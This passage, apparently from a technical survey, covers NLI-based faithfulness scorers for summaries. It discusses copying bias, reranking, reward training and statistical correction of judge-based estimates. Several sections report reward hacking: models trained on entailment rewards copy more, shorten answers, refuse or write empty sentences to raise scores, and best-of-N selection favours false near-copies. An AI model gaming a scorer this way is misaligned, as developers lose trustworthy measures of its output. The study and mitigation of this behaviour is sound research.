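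These models provide a baseline for judging other systems. For example, Loss Truncation, which leaves out training examples that the model fits badly, raised human-rated faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised coverage, a measure of copying, from 76.1% to 79.6%. Interpolating between the two nearest baseline models gives about 87.8% faithfulness at that coverage, so Loss Truncation did no better than ordinary training does when the summaries copy as much. Ladhak and colleagues' selection method had 84.2% faithfulness at 64.6% coverage, where the baseline would be about 81.7%. It looks worse than Loss Truncation on faithfulness alone but better once copying is taken into account.

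Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much a single model copied by penalising long copied passages as it generated summaries. They scored rewording from 0% to 100%. For a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 91.2% of summaries were factual at its usual rewording score of 17.6%, but only 76.7% were factual when the score rose to 70.8%.

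They propose two ways to adjust for this. One is to estimate each model's factuality at 50% rewording, which was 84.4% for this model and 68.9% for one trained on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles. The other combines factuality $F$ and rewording $A$ in a weighted average:

$$\frac{2F+A}{3}$$

This gives the model's usual output 66.7 and the heavily reworded version 74.7, although the reworded version contains far more errors. The average therefore measures how well an output balances faithfulness and rewording. Comparing systems at equal rewording is a better way to find out which is more faithful. Neither adjustment removes the bias if $F$ comes from a scorer that favours copying.

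In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, CNN and Daily Mail summaries needed higher thresholds than XSum summaries, partly because they copy more from their source articles. Even faithful XSum summaries tend to score lower, so a shared threshold suited to copied text would reject many of them and lower their pass rate.

### How well scorers resist the shortcuts

Scorers do more than count shared words. In figures that Luo and colleagues reproduce for the six datasets in the SummaC benchmark, a baseline that checks only whether names in the summary occur in the source averages 56.8% balanced accuracy, while SummaC-Conv averages 74.4%. But density is a stronger baseline, and it matched the scorers that Durmus and colleagues tested. The advantage also shrinks on summaries from better systems. According to *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy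 on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 78.9% for summaries by the oldest systems and 70.3% for those by BART and its contemporaries.

In Chen and Eger's robustness test, NLI scorers were also less affected by near-copies than similarity metrics were, which seems to conflict with the antonym results. But that test required only a correct ranking, and the scorers did best on it with a short reference. The MultiNLI checkers had to accept or reject a single sentence against a whole article. Overlap seems to cause the most errors when the premise is long and the decision depends on an absolute score.

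Changing the training data can weaken the shortcut. When Chen and colleagues added about 35,000 altered sentences to FactCC's training data, the share of antonym sentences it correctly rejected rose from 27% to 86%, and its accuracy on exact copies barely changed. The same rules produced the added training sentences and the test sentences, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of errors. Utama and colleagues trained a model on more natural errors and tested it on real summaries, divided into five groups by overlap. It beat a model trained on FactCC's errors in every group, and the gain was largest in the group with an overlap of 0.9.

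A third approach is to correct the score itself. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, had language models rewrite sentences from fact-checking articles so that they make sense on their own. "The rate doubled in 2016", for example, should become a sentence that names the rate. As with paraphrases, an unchanged copy would get full marks for entailment, so they multiply entailment by a penalty for overlap:

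$$\text{score} = E(p,s)\,\bigl(1-O(p,s)\bigr)$$

Here $E$ is the probability that the rewrite $p$ entails the original sentence $s$, and $O$ is the share of words in the rewrite that also occur in the original. The rewrite is the premise because it should contain everything in the original and more.

Suppose the rewrite is "The unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics", and $E$ is 0.95. Five of its 13 words match the original, so $O$ is 0.38 and the score is 0.58, whereas an exact copy scores 0.

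The penalty changed the ranking of the language models. Qwen3-14B had the highest average entailment, 0.91, but scored only 0.03 because it mostly made minimal edits. Llama 3.3 70B had an entailment of 0.67 and the highest score, 0.21. Its rewrites were also easier to find with a search engine and more useful for checking claims, which suggests that the penalty favors real improvements. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that the penalty makes a rewrite's score too low when the original sentence already makes sense on its own.

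The formula can also give a higher score to a rewrite that adds invented details. If the rewrite about unemployment added "and wages fell by half", it would still entail the original. Only five of its 18 words would match, and with $E$ unchanged the score would rise from 0.58 to 0.69. Two annotators found no factual inconsistencies in a sample of 200 outputs from Qwen3-235B, so invented details may be rare with strong models, but the score would not detect them. The penalty is also unsuitable for ordinary summaries, since a summary that copies a sentence accurately is still faithful.

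## Selecting or training outputs on the score

When a scorer is only used to measure outputs, a few wrong scores barely change the average. The same errors matter more when a developer uses the scores to choose outputs, because a bad output that scores too high is more likely to be chosen.

Suppose 80% of a system's summaries are faithful and score 0.90. Another 18% contain ordinary errors and score 0.30. The last 2% are false but reuse the source's words so closely that they score 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, this scorer has an excellent balanced accuracy of 95%. If the system writes several candidates per article and keeps the one with the highest score, the results are:

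| Candidates per article | Average score of the chosen summary | Chance that it is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.92 | 72% |
| 64 | 0.97 | 27% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four candidates is enough to remove almost all ordinary errors. With 64 candidates, there is a 73% chance that at least one is a false near-copy, which then always gets the highest score.

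Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?* why ordinary tests can miss a scorer's flaws on the outputs it scores highest. A flaw confined to the top-scoring 1% of a system's outputs hardly affects the scorer's average accuracy. But when the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates is selected, it comes from that 1% with probability $1-0.99^N$, which is 47% for 64 candidates.

Quality doesn't have to fall as the number of candidates grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a rise and then a decline in quality inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer still ranks outputs perfectly if all its scores are too high by the same amount. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, adding candidates keeps improving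 quality. If extreme errors are common enough, quality eventually returns to the average of unselected outputs. In public sets of 32 candidates per prompt, they found few declines, all in code generation. Those tests used reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer), so they don't show how often selecting with NLI scorers leads to a decline.

Even when selection helps, the winner's score is too optimistic. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the average overstatement, leaving aside errors common to all candidates, as

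$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa$ is the winner's average lead over the mean, in standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, $\kappa$ is 1.03 with four candidates and 1.77 with 16. If $\sigma$ is 0.10 and half the variance is noise, the winner's score is too high by about 0.05 with four candidates and 0.09 with 16.

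### Filtering and reranking

Filtering selects least strongly for very high scores, because an output only has to pass the threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 0.5, only 2.4% of the accepted summaries would be unfaithful, but a threshold of 0.95 would accept only the false near-copies.

Developers can also filter training data. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) removed the XSum training examples whose summaries an NLI model classified as not entailed, which left 60% of the data. When a model was trained on the remaining examples, the same NLI model classified 74.5% of its summaries as entailed, compared with 63.9% without filtering. Human raters found 31.3% of its summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3% without filtering, a difference within the margin of error.

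Reranking applies more pressure because the highest score wins. Falke and colleagues reranked candidates by comparing them with the source. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead compares each candidate $y$ with other samples $r_1, \dots, r_M$ from the same model and chooses the one with the highest average agreement:

$$\text{consensus}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u(y, r_j)$$

The function $u$ can be any metric that compares two texts. Selecting outputs on this score tends to eliminate errors that occur in only one or two samples, but it can favour an error that most samples share.

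Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, combined both kinds of comparison, using Chen and Eger's NLI metric to compare 16 candidates with 64 other samples and FENICE to compare the candidates with the source. They put the two scores on a common scale and weighted Chen and Eger's metric 0.75 and FENICE 0.25. They then scored the selected summaries with FIZZ, which also splits summaries into claims. For sampled summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the average FIZZ score rose from 39.4 to 52.4. Selecting by FENICE alone gave a higher average, 55.8, but FIZZ works so much like FENICE that it may overrate summaries selected by FENICE.

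The human results are less impressive. Three crowdworkers rated the summaries that a BART model wrote of 50 articles, using a different method to generate candidates. On a five-point scale, factuality averaged 4.79 without reranking, 4.74 with consensus alone and 4.87 with consensus and FENICE. With so few articles, these differences are too small to show that reranking made the summaries more faithful.

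### Steering the text as the model writes it

A developer can also apply the scorer before the text is complete. *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?* (Mersinias and Mahowald, 2023) did this one sentence at a time. The language model GPT-J continued 50 prompts, and an NLI model compared each new sentence with every earlier one. One version kept a sentence only if entailment was more probable than contradiction in every comparison, a second required contradiction to be more probable than entailment, and a third required a neutral probability above 0.85. Two annotators rated the results from 1 to 5.

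The best rule depended partly on how randomly GPT-J chose its words. In nucleus sampling, a model chooses from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to $p$, so a higher $p$ gives more varied text. The table shows the effect of each rule on the average rating, compared with unfiltered text:

| Rule | $p$ = 0.40 | $p$ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Favour entailment | Slightly worse, not significant | +0.49 |
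| Favour contradiction | Slightly better, not significant | About the same |
| Require neutral | +0.54 | +0.70 |

Predictable text tends to repeat itself. A repeated sentence is entailed by the earlier one, so favouring contradiction may help by removing repetition. More random text tends to drift from the prompt. Favouring entailment reduced this drift but made the text more repetitive. Favouring neutral worked best at both settings. A story or essay, like a conversation, should keep adding information, so a high entailment score is the wrong goal for open-ended writing.

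Harary and colleagues steered summaries one token at a time, using their checker for unfinished text. At each step, the checker computes the probability $p_i$ that the source entails the text so far plus candidate token $i$. If $p_i$ is below 0.5, the method changes the language model's raw number $\ell_i$ for that token to

$$\ell_i + \lambda \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives "Jeremy" a probability of 0.6 and "Nicky" 0.4, and the checker gives them entailment scores of 0.05 and 0.90. With $\lambda$ = 1, the probability of "Jeremy" falls to 0.07. The method leaves tokens above 0.5 unchanged, so a continuation gains nothing by raising its entailment score from 0.6 to 0.99. This should make the scorer's highest scores less of a problem than in reranking.

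Harary and colleagues judged the summaries with the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which they had not used for steering. The table gives the average percentage of supported sentences in summaries of 2,500 articles from each dataset:

| Llama model | XSum, ordinary | XSum, steered | CNN and Daily Mail, ordinary | CNN and Daily Mail, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
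| 3 billion | 76.2 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| 8 billion | 81.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 |

Ratings by GPT-4.1 also rose in every case. Steering increased the time per XSum summary from 5.3 to 7.2 seconds for the largest model. An earlier method, which completes the summary for every candidate token before scoring it, took 114 seconds with the smallest model and improved faithfulness less. Fluency hardly changed. The main results include no measure of copying, so some of the gain could come from summaries that stay closer to the source's wording.

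### Entailment as a reward

Training puts the most pressure on a scorer, because the model can learn to produce whatever scores well, including text it would rarely have written before. Roit and colleagues started with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that could already write XSum summaries and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The reward for a summary $y$ was

$$(1-\alpha)\ln e + \alpha\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

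Here $e$ is the entailment score with the article as premise, and $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and current models give the summary. The second term, a KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour. The logarithm also weakens the incentive to raise scores that are already high. Raising $e$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to $\ln e$, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10.

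They trained one version with a strong penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.2) and one with a weak penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.1), which also sampled more randomly. People judged 100 summaries from each system:

| Measure | Original model | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the NLI model used as reward | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Fully supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
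| Covers the important points, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density (average length of copied passages) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The NLI model accepted far too many summaries, but the improvement was real. With the weak penalty, its acceptance rate rose by 31 points and the human acceptance rate by 29. Copying increased only slightly, while summaries became 18% shorter. Of 60 cases where the NLI verdict changed during training with the strong penalty, 27 involved leaving out a detail. This was often an improvement, since systems trained on XSum tend to add details that the article doesn't contain.

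Training on the reward could not correct errors that the NLI model missed. Most raters found 39 of the 100 summaries from the weak-penalty version unsupported. In 28 of these, the unsupported part was a small addition such as a name, number or job title, and the NLI model had accepted most of these additions. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, although the article never gave his job. Model size also mattered, as a T5 model with 220 million parameters learned to raise its reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

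### When training rewards copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found a much worse result when they trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck judged supported. The last column measures whether the response contains the correct short answers:

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct answers |
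|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model copied more and wrote very little. Each penalty limited copying but led to more refusals and more uninformative sentences, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

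Copying can raise the reward even if the scorer judges every sentence correctly. If 90% of the sentences a model writes itself are supported and 97% of those it copies are, copying 40% of sentences gives a reward of 0.928. Copying 70% raises it to 0.949, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues gave credit only to sentences that the passages support, that are not mostly copied, and that the question alone doesn't support. They also compared each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so that a copied sentence could not benefit from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of these sentences that the passages support rose by 46%. One drawback is that the trained models refuse less often even when the passages don't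 contain the answer.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that training for factual precision tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers, and that rewarding detail as well can produce accurate but irrelevant answers.

### Learning from pairs on which two scorers agree

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used scores only to choose between two summaries. A model wrote two similar summaries of each article, and the researchers scored both with SummaC-Conv and with SBERTScore, which compares sentence vectors. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs that the two metrics ranked differently. On the remaining pairs, they trained the model to make the higher-scoring summary more probable relative to the other.

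On XSum, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Training BART on SummaC-Conv's preferences alone, with pairs taken from the two most probable summaries, gave 79.7. Using both metrics without discarding the pairs they disagreed on gave 78.5, so discarding those pairs was responsible for the improvement over the single metric. On Reddit posts, however, it slightly lowered the results for BART and GPT-J.

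AlignScore also checks whether the source supports a summary, so it may share some of SummaC-Conv's errors. When GPT-4o-mini compared the Llama model's XSum summaries from before and after this training for overall quality, it chose the later version only 42% of the time. Its explanations suggest that it preferred the earlier summaries because they included details that the trained model left out.

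### Checking that the improvement is real

The scorer used for selection or training can't show whether the outputs improved, and a similar scorer may not either. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and used a single metric to select one. Human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs. They generally found no improvement over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They rated the translations selected by MetricX-QE worse than the greedy ones, although six other neural metrics scored the selected translations higher.

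Combining metrics worked better. When Kovacs and colleagues chose the translation with the best average rank across several metrics, people rated the results significantly better than those from greedy decoding. In one case, two metrics favoured a translation in which a seller said an item was out of stock, when the seller had only said it had not yet shipped. Two others gave it lower scores, and a different translation had the best average rank.

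A second scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the opening example, suppose the second scorer gives low scores to 90% of the false near-copies, and each candidate gets the lower of its two scores. The chance of choosing a false near-copy from 64 candidates then falls from 73% to 12%. If the second scorer also gives them all high scores, the chance stays at 73%.

Developers should also track length, copying and refusals, since a higher score may mean only that the system writes less. Pham and colleagues counted it as a shortcut if copying, empty sentences or refusals rose by more than three percentage points, or if answers fell below 85% of their original length. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, but their method stayed within them on every model and dataset.

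People still need to check a sample of the outputs after selection or training, because a scorer that is accurate on ordinary outputs may be less accurate on these. Pham and colleagues checked outputs for 250 questions and found that unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, which confirmed the direction of the automatic results. A developer can also use labelled outputs to decide how many candidates to use. Gui and colleagues choose a limit on half the labelled data and test it on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half don't make the limit look better than it is.

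## Testing a scorer before relying on it

A scorer that does well on a public benchmark can still fail on a developer's own outputs, which may be longer, more heavily reworded or wrong in different ways. A test on those outputs can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from every system under comparison. Have at least two people judge each output against its source without seeing the scores.
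2. Divide the sample in two, keeping outputs from the same source together. Choose the threshold on one part and measure performance only on the other.
3. Run a word-overlap measure on the same outputs, with its own tuned threshold.
4. Score the outputs again with an empty source, then with the source of a different output.
5. Edit some outputs in ways that should change the score and others in ways that should not.

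### Choosing a threshold and measuring accuracy

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has already fixed the threshold and tests the scorer on 200 other outputs:

| Label from people | Scorer accepts | Scorer flags | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 faithful | 144 | 16 | 90% |
| 40 unfaithful | 18 | 22 | 55% |

The scorer's accuracy is 83% (166 of 200), only three points higher than accepting every output. Its balanced accuracy is 72.5%, compared with 50% for accepting every output. The scorer catches 55% of unfaithful outputs, but the sample has only 40 of them, so this rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 69%.

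Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain why balanced accuracy is the better guide when the aim is to compare systems. If two systems differ by 10 percentage points in their true share of unfaithful outputs, the difference in flagged outputs is smaller by a factor of

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Here sensitivity is the share of unfaithful outputs the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of faithful outputs it accepts. In the example, $J$ is 0.55 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.45, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4.5 points. Balanced accuracy is $(J+1)/2$, so it ranks scorers in the same order as $J$.

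Accuracy and balanced accuracy can rank scorers differently. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and accepted 85% of the other responses. The second caught 57% and accepted 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked the systems best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

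For the same reason, they recommend the threshold with the highest $J$. A developer who blocks every flagged output may want a different threshold, because each false alarm then blocks a good output.

### Removing the source and editing the output

When outputs are scored against the wrong source, almost none should pass, since even a faithful summary has no support in an unrelated article. If many still pass, the scorer is responding mainly to the output itself. The developer can also calculate ROC AUC from these scores and the original labels. A result well above 0.5 means that an output's wording partly predicts its label. This can be legitimate, for example if a system's longer summaries really do contain more errors. Even then, the scorer should do clearly better with the right source than with the wrong one.

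Swapping in a different source is a fairer test than leaving the premise empty, because an empty premise is an unusual input for an NLI model. The test is harder if the new source covers a similar topic. With a language-model judge, the swap can also show whether the judge accepts statements based on facts from its training rather than the source.

For the editing test, Ramprasad and Wallace recommend pairing each source with several versions of a summary, some containing errors of varying severity and others only harmless rewording. Such a test can show that a scorer is insensitive to corrections. QuestEval's scores, for instance, did not rise meaningfully when people corrected the errors.

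The developer can then compare how much harmless edits change the scores with how much the scores differ between systems. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding an empty phrase often raised scores by more than the gap between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and those from smaller ones such as BART. If filler changes a scorer's results this much, a similar gap between two systems doesn't show that one is more faithful. People also need to check any edits that a language model made.

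### Estimating how many outputs are unfaithful

Suppose the scorer from the example now flags 19% of 1,000 new outputs. Some of these are false alarms, and the scorer has missed some unfaithful outputs. If $\theta$ is the true share of unfaithful outputs, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the expected share of flagged outputs is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

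$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.19-0.10}{0.55-0.10} = 0.20$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Its denominator is $J$, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when $J$ is zero, because the test is then equally likely to flag true cases and non-cases.

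The uncorrected 19% is close to 20% only by coincidence. If 5% of outputs were unfaithful, the same scorer would flag about 12% of outputs, and if half were unfaithful, it would flag 32.5%. Uncorrected figures are therefore too high when errors are rare and too low when they are common.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for random variation in both the labelled sample and the new one. In the example, it runs from about 8% to 32%. Scoring an unlimited number of new outputs would narrow it only to about 9% to 31%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of labels. With ten times as many labels and the same error rates, the interval would be about 14% to 27%.

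If the new outputs come from the same system and the same kind of source as the labelled ones, the labels alone give a better estimate. People found 40 of 200 outputs unfaithful, which is 20%, with an interval of about 15% to 26%. The correction is more useful when the error rate may have changed, such as after a system update. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid after such a change if the scorer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

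Even if unfaithful outputs are rare, a developer shouldn't collect labels only from the outputs that the scorer flagged, because this leaves out the errors it missed and makes its sensitivity look too high. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the labelled and new samples are independent, so the developer shouldn't count the labelled outputs again among the new ones.

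The formula can even give impossible answers. If the scorer flagged 7% of the outputs, the estimate would be −7%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that negative estimates are common and that the usual correction treats the error rates as exactly known.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with both problems. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The study set negative estimates to zero and calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the error rates. The method still assumes that the error rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs.

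### When error rates differ between systems

That assumption is especially risky in a comparison between a system that copies and one that rewords. Suppose system A copies a lot and has the error rates from the example. The scorer catches the same 55% of unfaithful outputs from system B, but it flags 25% of B's faithful outputs because they are heavily reworded. Here is what happens if a developer corrects both results with A's error rates:

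| | Truly unfaithful | Flagged | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| System B | 10% | 28% | 40% |

B makes half as many errors as A but appears to make twice as many. The systems were already in the wrong order before the correction, which widened the gap between them from 9 points to 20.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal with real data. Two language models judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions in mathematics and biology. The table shows $J$ for each combination:

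| Subject | Judge | Gemma's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges assessed Qwen's answers much better than Gemma's. In one case, using the same error rates for both models made the corrected difference confidently negative when the true difference was positive.

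Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each system, along with the difference in $J$ between systems and its confidence interval. If the interval is far from zero, the systems shouldn't share error rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that they can, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

An alternative called PPI++ starts from the share of unfaithful outputs in a labelled sample from the system itself. It then adjusts this according to whether the scorer flags more of the new outputs than of the labelled ones:

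$$\theta = \text{labelled share} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged, new} - \text{flagged, labelled})$$

The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to reduce the variance. In the example, the scorer flagged 38 of the 200 labelled outputs, or 19%, the same share as among the new outputs, so the estimate stays at 20% for any weight. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable when error rates differed between systems. However, it needs separate labels for each system.

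### What a large benchmark found in 2022

In the most extensive early comparison, *TRUE* (2022), Honovich and colleagues converted 11 labelled datasets into a common format and tested 12 metrics on them. The table gives ROC AUC multiplied by 100. "NLI" is an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on Adversarial NLI, and "Questions" is a version of the question-answering method Q². "Combined" averages these two scores and SummaC-ZS. "Overlap" is an F1 score for shared words.

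| Task | Dataset | NLI | SummaC-ZS | Questions | Combined | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | FRANK | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 | 76.1 |
| Summaries | SummEval | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| Summaries | MNBM | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 76.6 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | QAGS, CNN and Daily Mail | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 63.8 |
| Summaries | QAGS, XSum | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 51.1 |
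| Dialogue | BEGIN | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Dialogue | Q² dataset | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 | 65.9 |
| Dialogue | DialFact | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 90.4 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrases | PAWS | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 51.1 |
| Fact-checking | FEVER | 93.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 |
| Fact-checking | VitaminC | 88.3 | 97.9 | 81.4 | 96.1 | 61.4 |
| | **Average without fact-checking** | **81.5** | **81.4** | **80.7** | **86.0** | **63.8** |

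The average leaves out the fact-checking sets because SummaC-ZS was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. NLI and question answering had similar averages but did well on different datasets, and combining them helped. The NLI model combined with question answering scored 84.7, compared with 83.8 for the two NLI methods combined.

The NLI model's accuracy was lower than its ROC AUC might suggest, as in Opitz's test of thresholds. It averaged 74.7%, even though *TRUE* tuned and tested a separate threshold on each dataset.

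BEGIN and PAWS show why the word-overlap baseline matters. On BEGIN, counting shared words scored 86.4 and the NLI model 82.6. Faithful replies have an average overlap of 0.553 with their source, compared with 0.207 for unfaithful ones, so a high score on BEGIN is weak evidence that a scorer captures meaning. On PAWS, whose pairs mostly reorder the same words, the average overlap is 0.938 for paraphrases and 0.934 for the other pairs, so the overlap score performs close to chance.

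ROUGE-L, however, accounts for word order and reached 82.2 on PAWS, only about four points below the NLI model. A developer should therefore try more than one simple baseline and compare the scorer with the best.

All three leading methods did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens. Length may not be the only cause, because nearly all the long sources are paired with summaries, while the dialogue and paraphrase datasets have short sources. The NLI and question-answering methods still scored above 82.5 on sources longer than 500 tokens.

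Some apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels. Honovich and colleagues found wrong labels in 35 of 80 examples that all three leading methods seemed to misjudge, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect scorer would appear only 90% accurate.

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an audit of LLM-AggreFact and the fact-checking dataset HoVer that found 9.1% of examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. Such examples could change the order of the top systems on LLM-AggreFact because their scores are close.

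Developers should also check their own labels. They should recheck the cases where people and the scorer disagree and a random sample of those where they agree, because rechecking the disagreements alone can only raise the scorer's apparent accuracy.

### From news articles to chats and clinical trials

A scorer's good results on news are weak evidence that it will work on other kinds of text. In *ED-FAITH*, Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li (2022) tested metrics on summaries of everyday chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset. One metric, CTC, predicts whether each word of a summary is consistent with the source. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.43 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries but only 0.11 on the chat summaries. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word runs shared with a reference summary, reached 0.26 on the chat summaries.

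Training on the new domain improved BARTScore but made CTC worse. BARTScore's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.33 after training on SAMSum summaries, and to 0.34 when the training also included deliberately wrong summaries. CTC's correlation fell from 0.12 to 0.07. Huang and colleagues suspect that CTC's method of generating wrong examples doesn't suit dialogue. They didn't test a plain entailment scorer, so the study shows a problem with faithfulness metrics in general, not with NLI in particular.

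*Faithful by Design* tests NLI in a specialised domain, but its correlation of 0.30 between entailment and human scores comes from only 51 clinical trial summaries. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the scorer could be nearly useless or fairly good. About 320 summaries would narrow the interval to roughly 0.20 to 0.40. One person did all the labelling, so there is no way to tell how far another reader would have agreed.

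The scorer failed to detect unsupported claims, the most common problem. This aspect had the worst average human rating of the six assessed, 1.55 out of 3, and its ratings had a correlation of −0.06 with mean entailment. The study suggests that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score as long as it doesn't contradict the trial record. But a correct NLI model would give such a claim a low score, so the definition of entailment doesn't explain the failure. The small model may have handled trial records badly, and averaging over sentences can hide a single invented claim.

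In the study's main experiment, adding related medical abstracts to the prompts raised mean entailment by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, this increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. But entailment was unrelated to unsupported claims in the labelled sample, so the increase doesn't show that the new summaries contain fewer unsupported claims.

### NLI scorers and language-model judges

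A developer whose NLI scorer fails these tests may want to try a language-model judge instead. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) compared the two on 3,000 answers that five language models gave to questions from five datasets. Three people decided whether each answer matched a reference answer. The NLI scorer took the question and the language model's answer as the premise, and the question and the reference answer as the hypothesis. A second version of the scorer also checked whether the reference answer appeared word for word in the language model's answer.

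| Method | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every answer correct | about 73% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 56.2% | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 0.641 |
| NLI | 83.6% | 0.654 |
| NLI with word match | 84.5% | 0.660 |

The first row follows from the paper's reported scores for word overlap. GPT-4o and the plain NLI model differ by about one answer in 3,000. The abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9%, which doesn't match the results table.

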